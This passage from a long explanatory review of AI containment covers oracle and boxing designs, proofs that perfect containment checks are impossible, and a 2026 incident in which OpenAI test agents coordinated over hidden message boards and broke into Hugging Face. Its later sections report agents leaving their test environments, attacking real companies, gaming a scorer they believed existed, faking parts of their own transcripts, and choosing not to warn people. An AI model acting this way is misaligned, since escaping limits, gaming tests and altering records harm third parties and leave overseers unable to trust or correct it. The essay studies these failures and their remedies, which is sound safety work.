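Two of the results suggest ways to protect gatekeepers. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. A laboratory could slow the system down and make staff wait, without talking to it, before acting on a request for more freedom. But limiting length and speed only made these models as persuasive as expert humans, and it might be less effective against a superintelligence.

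Experience with a system may help too, if people discover its mistakes. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet influenced people's quiz answers more than paid human persuaders did, whether it steered them towards right or wrong answers. People followed its advice less over repeated interactions once they had seen that it was unreliable.

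### The case for oracles, and against them

Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg made the fullest early study of oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, accepts the main point of the AI-box experiments. An oracle could offer its keepers a world without poverty or disease, exploit rivalries between them, or supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. It could also become so important to the economy that nobody dared turn it off, as happened with Leinster's logics.

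*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* still recommends boxing, because confining the oracle removes the other ways out. It recommends simple barriers over complex ones, since an oracle might get past an advanced electronic lock but couldn't break through a wall without limbs. Staff could also reset the oracle after each run to disrupt long-term plans, or keep it inside several layers of simulated reality.

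The paper also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe independent agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an agent different values, but all of them could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. This helps the engineers more than it helps everyone else, because a dictator could still ask an accurate oracle how to crush a rebellion.

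To check whether an oracle is honest, the paper proposes asking it only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then thoroughly checking a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. Staff must choose the sample afterwards, so that the oracle can't tell which answers they will check. If the oracle lied in 1 per cent of its answers, the chance that a sample of 1,000 contained no lies would be 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. But if it lied only once in 10,000 answers, the sample would contain no lies about 90 per cent of the time. The method therefore works poorly against an oracle that lies only when the answer matters most.

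Another check is to ask several isolated oracles the same question. If they can't communicate, they can deceive us only by each coming up with the same lie. That should be hard for systems with different designs and goals, but easier if they are similar enough to predict each other's answers. That risk is close to Schroeder de Witt's worry about hidden channels.

*Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, from November 2025, takes this idea further by proposing that several superintelligences, each in its own box, check one another's proofs that they are aligned. People would not talk to them at all. A system would be released only after others with good records had verified its proof. This removes the human gatekeeper, but according to the proposal, keeping several superintelligences adds to the risk that one escapes. If each of ten boxes had an independent 1 per cent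 chance of failing, the chance that at least one failed would be nearly 10 per cent.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded only that an oracle "might be safer" than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. The companion paper makes a stronger comparison, calling oracles "strictly safer" but still "not particularly safe". According to that paper, further work on boxes and checks is likely to bring only minor gains, while there is much more room for progress on the oracle's goals.

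### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle may have an incentive to influence people even if its only goal is to be right. Suppose a government asks an oracle whether a shaky bank will fail this month, and the oracle earns one point for a correct forecast. The bank has a 70 per cent chance of surviving if the oracle predicts survival or if nobody hears a forecast. If the oracle predicts failure, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 95 per cent. The oracle therefore has the best chance of earning the point if it predicts failure, even though that prediction makes the bank much more likely to fail.

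In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described a way to remove this motive. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only when its answer stays hidden from people. After the oracle answers, a random device occasionally hides the answer, and a machine later compares it with what happened to set the reward. People read the other answers.

With a 1 per cent hiding rate, the bank forecasts have these values to the oracle:

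| Forecast | Expected reward if people always read it and every forecast counts | Expected reward if only hidden forecasts count |
|---|---|---|
| The bank will survive | 0.70 | 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007 |
| The bank will fail | 0.95 | 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 |

The counterfactual oracle therefore predicts that the bank will survive. The expected rewards for the two forecasts are tiny, but the hiding rate reduces both by the same factor, so it does not affect which is larger. Because the oracle has to answer before it knows whether people will see the forecast, it gives the same honest forecast in the 99 per cent of cases when they do.

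The design rests on the assumption that an answer people read can never affect the oracle's reward. Suppose the oracle could write a message that was useless as a forecast but had some chance of persuading a reader to award it the point anyway. If the device hid 1 per cent of answers, people would read the message 99 times out of 100, so a chance of just over 0.7 per cent would be enough for it to earn more on average than the honest forecast. If the device hid half the answers, the message would have to persuade readers more than 70 per cent of the time. Hiding more answers therefore makes the design more robust, but people lose more of the answers they wanted.

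The oracle must also seek reward only for the current question. If it sought future rewards too, it could use an answer that people read to make them ask easier questions later. If a laboratory had several oracles and hid one's answer to a question, it would have to hide the others' answers too. Otherwise, one oracle might get a higher reward because of how people reacted to another's answer.

Even if all this works, the oracle forecasts a world in which nobody has seen its forecast. That makes it good for warning people what will happen if they do nothing, but less useful for predicting what will happen after they respond. The scoring machine also needs an outcome to compare with the answer. It can check a forecast about a bank, but it can't check a proposed cure for a disease if nobody sees the cure and tests it. For such questions, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest a second design, in which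 the oracle can choose only from a short list of answers.

### Ending the episode when the door opens

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter describe a different kind of boxed system in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). A human operator sits with a computer in a sealed room, makes requests and rewards the system for its responses. The operator can leave at any time, but opening the door ends the episode. The system is "myopic", meaning it tries to maximise reward only within the current episode.

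Suppose the system could get 8 points in an hour by giving helpful answers, or 5 points by giving answers that would also lead the operator to put it in charge of a power station the next day. It prefers the helpful answers, because the episode will end before the operator reaches the power station, so control of the station can't earn it any points. Chalmers wanted a box that let no information out, but this design lets the operator leave with everything he has learned. It is meant to remove any reason for the system to shape that information to influence events outside.

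The design addresses the pursuit of power, but it does not prevent every bad answer. The system's score still depends on the man in the room. If he rewards answers that sound impressive, the system will learn to give them, and some may be wrong. He might then act on a bad plan outside the room, even though the system had no goals there.

Its main assumption concerns what the system learns about where rewards come from. The system might conclude that its reward is the number the operator types before the door opens, or that it is the number that ends up in the computer's records, which somebody could change a week later. If nobody has ever changed the records, both theories fit the system's experience equally well, but a system that adopted the second would have a reason to influence people after the episode ended.

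Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter make the system favour theories that take less memory to compute. They assume that a theory in which events outside the room affect the reward will need more memory than one that covers only the room, because it has to represent more of the world. Given this and some more technical assumptions, they prove that the system will very probably settle on a theory that gives it no motive to influence events outside the room. They also prove that it will eventually collect reward at least as well as a human mentor, who takes over some of the time so that the system can learn.

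The assumption about memory is plausible, but the proof cannot establish it. To predict an operator well, a system might have to represent much of the world that shaped him, and including what he does after leaving might then take little extra memory. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, as "asymptotically" in the title indicates. The idealised learner in the proof compares an enormous range of theories, which no real computer could do. The usual training of a language model does not select its beliefs by how much memory they take, so the guarantee would not apply to such a model even in a sealed room.

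### A system that explains instead of acting

The counterfactual oracle and the boxed learner both still pursue a reward. To avoid this, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would try to understand the world without trying to change it. Of its two parts, one would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer.

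Today's chatbots learn to imitate human writing and then to give responses that people like. A Scientist AI would instead treat writing as something to explain. If it read a claim that a medicine works, it would take this as evidence that somebody made the claim, perhaps because it was true or because they were selling the medicine. It should also keep several theories when the data fit them all, so that it doesn't become too confident in one.

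Bengio and colleagues want to use such a system for scientific research and as a guardrail around AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm. If the limit were 1 per cent, the guardrail would block an action with an estimate of 3 per cent. This could supply the kind of detector that Guillotine does not specify, provided that the Scientist AI could interpret the agent's plans well enough to predict the harm.

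The proposal assumes that engineers can train a system to predict extremely well without giving it goals of its own. This assumption seems more likely to hold if they never reward the system for the effects of its answers. But the answers to many questions depend on what agents would do. If somebody asks what the best strategist in the world would advise, an accurate answer requires the system to work out a plan as that strategist would, and the plan may serve the strategist's aims instead of the user's. The paper only sets out a research programme, so it can't settle whether a very capable Scientist AI would stay free of goals.

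### Would safe answers be enough?

Even an honest oracle can give a dangerous answer. Suppose a city asks for the cheapest way to stop a river from flooding, and the oracle describes a dam that would stop the floods but ruin the farms downstream. The answer is accurate, but the city's question didn't mention protecting the farms. Engineers would probably notice the problem in the plans for a dam. People would be less likely to notice a similar problem in a new virus treatment or a redesign of the financial system that no human fully understood.

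People can check some answers without understanding how the oracle found them. A computer can verify a formal proof, and doctors can test a medicine in a small trial. But a plan that works only if a whole country adopts it at once can't be tested on a small scale. If people follow such plans because earlier ones turned out well, they no longer provide much of a safeguard, and the oracle has almost as much influence as a system that acts on its own.

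Customers also prefer finished work to answers, and a short program can get finished work from an oracle. The program asks the oracle what to do next, does it, reports the result and asks again. The oracle still only answers questions, but together with the program it forms an agent. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would also learn better, because they can choose which actions to try and which information to collect. A company that sold only answers would have to stop its customers from building agents this way while its rivals sold agents ready-made.

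*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that the world is unlikely to be persuaded to give up AI research, and expresses the hope that developers will at least choose oracles over more general systems. But a safe oracle in one laboratory does not restrain an agent in another. To restrain that agent, the oracle's owners would need to get something useful from it, such as a way to find flaws in other systems or an alignment method that their competitors would adopt. They would also have to be able to check the method before relying on it, and to get it before another developer's agent made it too late to use.

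## Has containment been proved impossible?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can write a program that reads any other program and reports whether running it would be safe. A laboratory could use such a program to check an AI system before relying on it. The paper's mathematics is sound, but it establishes much less than the title suggests. Many popular accounts wrongly took it to mean that safe AI is mathematically impossible.

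### The halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions, and its input is the data it works on. If a program doubles numbers and its input is 7, its output is 14. A program's instructions can also be the input to another program. A universal machine takes any program and an input, and does what that program would do with that input. An ordinary computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is limited.

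Some programs finish, such as one that counts to ten and stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 with no instruction to stop. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that no such number exists, so nobody knows whether this program ever stops.

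The halting problem is to write a single program that predicts, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. If somebody claimed to have such a predictor, we could write a program that runs the predictor on a copy of its own instructions. If the prediction is that it will stop, it runs forever, and if the prediction is that it will run forever, it stops, so the predictor is wrong either way. Waiting to see what happens doesn't solve the problem, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow.

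### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a perfect safety system made of two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its data D, and returns "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns "true" and otherwise lets it run. For a superintelligent machine, D would be the state of the world. Harm must always return an answer without hurting anybody, so it can't work by running R in the world and observing the result.

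The proof that no such function exists is short:

1. Choose any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I without affecting the outside world, and then does something that harms people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far and harms nobody.
4. A perfect Harm function would therefore return "true" for HaltHarm exactly when T stops.
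5. Anyone who had that function could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no perfect Harm function, and no perfect Control function based on it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program for which the harmful act is opening a safe. The program searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and opens the safe only if it finds one. There are no counterexamples below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the safe would stay shut for a very long time, but a checker would have to settle the conjecture to be certain whether the program would ever open it.

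HaltHarm is not itself intelligent, so to apply the proof to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a system could simulate a universal machine and perform at least one operation that harms people. It could then run any program and do harm afterwards, so predicting its behaviour in every case would require predicting the behaviour of every program.

Their second result is that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. It relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Alfonseca and colleagues count "display superintelligence" as one of these properties. This would be a problem for a laboratory that planned to tighten its precautions when a system became superintelligent.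 However, the laboratory has to assess only its own system, and it could tighten its precautions well before that point.

### What the proof leaves open

Under the 2021 paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Never switching the machine on would prevent all harm from it but would not count as containment, because it would also block harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect way of sorting programs into harmful and harmless, but it does not prove that a machine can get out of a box.

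The proof also depends on the harmful operation being available. If a computer isn't connected to a safe, nobody has to predict whether its program would try to open the safe. Physical isolation works by removing harmful operations, but it has engineering limits in practice, and an answer from an isolated system can still cause harm through the person who reads it.

The first version of *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) called "such containment" impossible in principle. The 2021 version narrows this to "total containment" and accepts that approximate checks might work with an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate. It also mentions Clarke's story about the telephone network and points out that people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified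 for a superintelligence, but they acknowledge that computability theory can't settle the question.

The main objection came from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts that no procedure can check every program, but points out that engineers only need to check particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have even verified that an operating system was correctly implemented.

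The CSER researchers also question the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose calculations that help with what they are doing. Engineers could likewise design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. The researchers concede that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, and call this "a great potential source of risk".

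Even tiny programs can be very hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of "busy beavers", the simple machines that write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. The five-state busy beaver takes 47,176,870 steps to stop, and when they wrote, nobody had proved that about 40 other five-state machines never stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof that a computer could check. But any method of settling such cases has to become more complex without limit as the number of states grows.

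### A loop that a checker can approve

Suppose a program controls the heating in a greenhouse, and its engineers want to prove that it never sets the thermostat above 30 degrees. The program first sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, then reads a sensor five times and raises the setting by 0, 1 or 2 degrees after each reading.

A checker can prove a limit on the setting without predicting the sensor readings. The setting is at most 20 + 2n degrees after n passes through the loop, and the loop ends after five passes, so the setting can never exceed 30 degrees. This argument covers all 3⁵ = 243 possible histories of the program, which has three choices on each pass.

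Suppose the program instead raises the setting 1 degree at a time until the sensor reports that the greenhouse is warm enough. If the sensor broke, the setting could keep rising, so the checker should reject this version.

A cautious checker approves a program only if it finds a proof of safety within a fixed time, and rejects everything else. It doesn't have to solve the halting problem, because it can reject a program without determining whether the program is dangerous.

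Linux uses a cautious checker for small programs that run in its kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could crash the whole computer. Since 2019 the checker has accepted loops if it can establish that they end. According to eBPF Docs, a loop that runs 20 instructions up to 100 times, with a few branches, counts as a few thousand instructions towards the checker's complexity limit. The Linux news site LWN explains that the checker still rejects some programs that may be correct and safe, because they have too many possible states and loop passes to check.

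### The price of caution

Any checker that never approves a harmful program has to reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the checker on its own code, opens the safe if the checker approves it, and otherwise does nothing. Such a checker can't approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. The program therefore does nothing, so it is harmless, but the checker still doesn't approve it. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the checker.

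The number of harmless programs a checker rejects depends on its rules. Pérez-Acle tried a very crude rule on toy machines, approving only those that didn't contain the forbidden operation. The rule approved 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Better methods reached a verdict on 98.2 per cent of 483,641 very short programs, and every verdict was correct.

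Ordinary programs rarely resemble the ones in the impossibility proofs. When Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status was known. But these programs were random, whereas a hostile AI might write one specifically to fool a checker.

If the question is limited to whether a program will open the safe within an hour, a checker can answer it by running the program in a sandbox for an hour. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that in every case, because a program could use the hour to run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. A laboratory could instead let the program run and block the forbidden operation when it occurs. This works well for opening a safe, but not for harm that nobody recognises until later.

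Rejecting a harmless kernel program is usually a small loss, since a programmer can rewrite it. For AI, the rejected programs might include the most useful ones. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. This is plausible, but their theorem doesn't prove it. The CSER researchers reply that the problems people care about are not arbitrary either.

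### Can an AI system stay within what engineers can prove?

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build AI from parts already proved safe, combined in ways that preserve the proof. It also argues that every system should be guaranteed to stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network meets that requirement because it takes a fixed amount of arithmetic. Developers could then run a "judge" program on each output and replace any it rejected with a harmless default.

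The guarantee may no longer hold when someone runs the network in a loop as an agent, because the loop might never end and the judge has assessed only single outputs. Melo and colleagues would therefore limit the number of steps, which also limits how long the agent can work.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) argues that current agents already have the freedom that causes the problem. A language model alone does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text, but an agent can also write programs and run them on a general-purpose computer. The agent could run any program, wait for it to finish and then run a dangerous one, as HaltHarm does. Engineers could forbid arbitrary subroutines, as CSER suggested, but customers want agents largely because they can write and run code.

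If the agent's memory and running time are limited, the question becomes decidable, but Franco and Gershenson show that the worst cases remain intractable. They also show that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together, so proving each one safe would not be enough.

Self-improvement adds a difficulty, because a proof covers only the version the engineers checked. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next change. Gumbau Mezquita adds that this doesn't make self-modifying systems unsafe.

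Engineers could still reject any change that did not come with a proof that the new version keeps the property. They would lose many harmless improvements, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to relax the rule. The engineers would also have to keep the proof checker out of the system's reach, or the system might modify it instead of proving anything.

A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. The 2021 theorem avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a single known operation. Franco and Gershenson point out that Alice might call a program safe if it damages Bob but spares her, and that both might approve a program without noticing that it hurts Eve. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty of their design. Even in the greenhouse, a proof that the setting stays below 30 degrees doesn't show whether 30 degrees is good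 for the plants. This is a bigger obstacle to proving alignment than to proving containment, because "sends nothing over the network" is much easier to define than "harms nobody".

Current models are also far too large to check case by case. A message of 100 characters is about 800 bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰ possible messages, or more than 10²⁴⁰. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable amount of computation. The greenhouse checker used a simple rule in the program's text instead of examining each history, but nobody knows how to find comparable rules among the billions of numbers in a language model.

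Engineers might do better to verify the much smaller program that controls what the model can reach, as Mickens and colleagues propose for Guillotine's hypervisor. Such a proof would limit the model's actions without predicting them. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro are more ambitious about proof. They subtitled *Provably safe systems* (2023) "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

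### Yampolskiy's broader claim

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can't fully control advanced AI and can hope only for "safer AI", never 100 per cent safe AI. He complains that researchers work on the control problem without first showing that it has a solution. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that recursively improves itself, and accepts that engineers can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses.

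Part of Yampolskiy's argument doesn't involve computability. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. Under "explicit control" the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under "implicit control" it waits for a safe place. Under "aligned control" it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop, and under "delegated control" it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy concludes that people can keep control and risk giving bad orders, or hand control to the machine, but can't have both control and safety. There is a real tension between the two, but most people would say that a car that waits for a safe place to stop is still under the passenger's control.

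Yampolskiy has since compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, sets out his reasoning. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after an existential failure. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. A self-modifying system could also store parts of its code outside itself, where no guarantee would cover them.

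Yampolskiy doesn't identify a law that rules out lasting control in the way the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion. A small continuing risk also doesn't always add up to near-certain failure. If containment had a 1 per cent chance of failing every year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be about 63 per cent. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the chance of it ever failing would be only about 10 per cent. Yampolskiy could reasonably reply that the risk is more likely to rise as the system improves, but that wouldn't prove containment impossible.

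*On Controllability of AI* quotes several researchers who had written that control might be possible. Yudkowsky warned that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought that failing to solve the problem so far was not very strong evidence that it had no solution. After allowing for the views of others, Tobias Baumann put the chance of aligning AI with its operators' goals, at least in a narrow sense, at about 80 per cent.

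Yampolskiy objects that these are opinions without proofs, but he acknowledges that the statements he collected on his own side lack proofs too. Some of the disagreement is about time. Yudkowsky said he would feel relaxed about the problem if people had 200 years to work on it and no penalty for failure, which is compatible with his later pessimism about what will happen.

Yampolskiy also quotes an argument that would apply even if verification worked perfectly. After a laboratory proved its AI safe, somebody could still copy the program, remove its safeguards and distribute the result, or independently build an equally capable system without safeguards.

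## What have real departures from test environments shown?

Real incidents can help a laboratory estimate how often its own container will fail, which a proof about every possible program can't do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Two accounts of the break-in came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report described what happened and what the company would change. OpenAI had also given access to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructed what the agents did and studied the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

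### What OpenAI was testing

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden text, and is told that it will fail if it gets the text any other way. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

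About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. Nearly all the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

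### What the agents reached

On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a way to leave messages for the others. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They gave one another assignments and sometimes vetoed one another's plans. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even given a very long time.

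The agents also reached the internet, and on 11 July they began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrative access across several groups of machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used somebody's account at another company and broke into software that a cloud provider's customer was running.

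Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents had attacked anybody.

### Ten weeks of warnings

The agents' behaviour had been developing since May, during both training and testing.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
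|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another | No known response |
| 26 May | Reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended | An internal team saw some of the activity at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
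| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with the attack |

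OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack, and did so 69 days after the first message. The alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken longer to make the connection.

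Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed chances. Babcock and colleagues had worried that staff would ignore tripwires after too many false alarms. In June the tripwire worked, and staff correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym. But an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to do things that look like hacking, so the explanation may have made the alert seem less serious than it was.

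The case also shows how hard it is to meet two of the requirements in *The AGI Containment Problem*, a secure reset and isolated tests. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the shared service on 6 July. But it had trained the research model while the earlier message board was in use, and agents using that model had a new board running within about two days. Wiping a computer between tests does not undo what a model learned in training. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found digital keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the service.

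### What were the agents trying to achieve?

Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to pass without solving them. Within hours of setting up the main message board, they worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the text improperly.

Hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to find out how to deceive a scorer that, as Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI did not use. The agents could have got perfect marks by submitting the text they already had.

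OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, saying that the agents wanted to find the solutions online, but in both accounts they wanted to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30, but the researchers had no time to check its work closely.

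The agents showed much less interest in surviving. Some deliberately ended or endangered their own runs to collect information for the others. One accepted what another agent called "permadeath" after reasoning that it could probably no longer pass anyway. Another was reluctant to give up its remaining budget but apparently went ahead. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which would have resisted being unplugged, these agents mostly pursued other instrumental goals, such as information, access and working credentials. This is only weak evidence about systems with longer tasks, because these agents expected to stop running soon in any case.

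The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack anyway. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered the plan manipulative, and the other agent obeyed.

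Wijk and colleagues examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found none in which an agent tried to warn people. Between three and six agents considered it, and some decided that it was not their job or that they had no way to do it. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on AI systems to report one another. But OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents, so a model trained to watch for misconduct might do better.

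Some agents also faked parts of the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the changes were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, with very little about hiding from people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different records, but a laboratory could hardly call its logs trustworthy if agents had altered some of the transcripts it gave to investigators.

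### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board.

It also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. During at least one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment increasingly often.

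In several early cases, the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet and couldn't open the files it needed, so it tried to break out to the internet. Another had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time. The site had no such setting, so the agent took full control of the computer to change the time. Nobody had given these agents a drive to escape. This fits the argument in "The Off-Switch Game" that an unfinished task can be enough of a motive, although the obstacle here was a missing tool rather than an off switch.

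Wijk and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. They had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the research model. The company set the dates, agreed with them on the questions they could investigate, and could redact non-public information. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to get through the transcripts, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They didn't investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

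### Failed barriers and tests left connected

OpenAI had tried to keep the ExploitGym agents off the internet, but its barrier failed. Anthropic's models, by contrast, were already connected to the internet because their tests were wrongly configured. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the models had broken into three real organisations during these tests, some of which took place as early as April. It therefore took Anthropic up to about three months to find out and tell the public.

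These two kinds of failure need very different remedies. Checking that a test is disconnected takes some care but no new science, while building a barrier that holds against a capable hacker is much harder. Leaving through an open connection is also weaker evidence about an agent's motive. An agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise has misjudged where the exercise ends, rather than decided to ignore a boundary it recognised.

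OpenAI's other cases seem mixed. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that some models used internet access in unintended ways or "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases, and called the attack on Hugging Face the most severe it had found. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki, and that the European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about it. According to Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, the company disclosed in September that agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways.

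The full number of cases is in dispute. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the suit alleges that the company lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing and disclosed only 27 of those cases. No court has yet tested these claims.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A list of incidents can't show how common they are, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which gives a rough rate of 8 per cent of runs. That would be tolerable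 if a laboratory ran ten agents and watched each one, but a similar rate among 10,000 agents would mean about 800 runs to investigate.

### Loss of control, or a badly run test?

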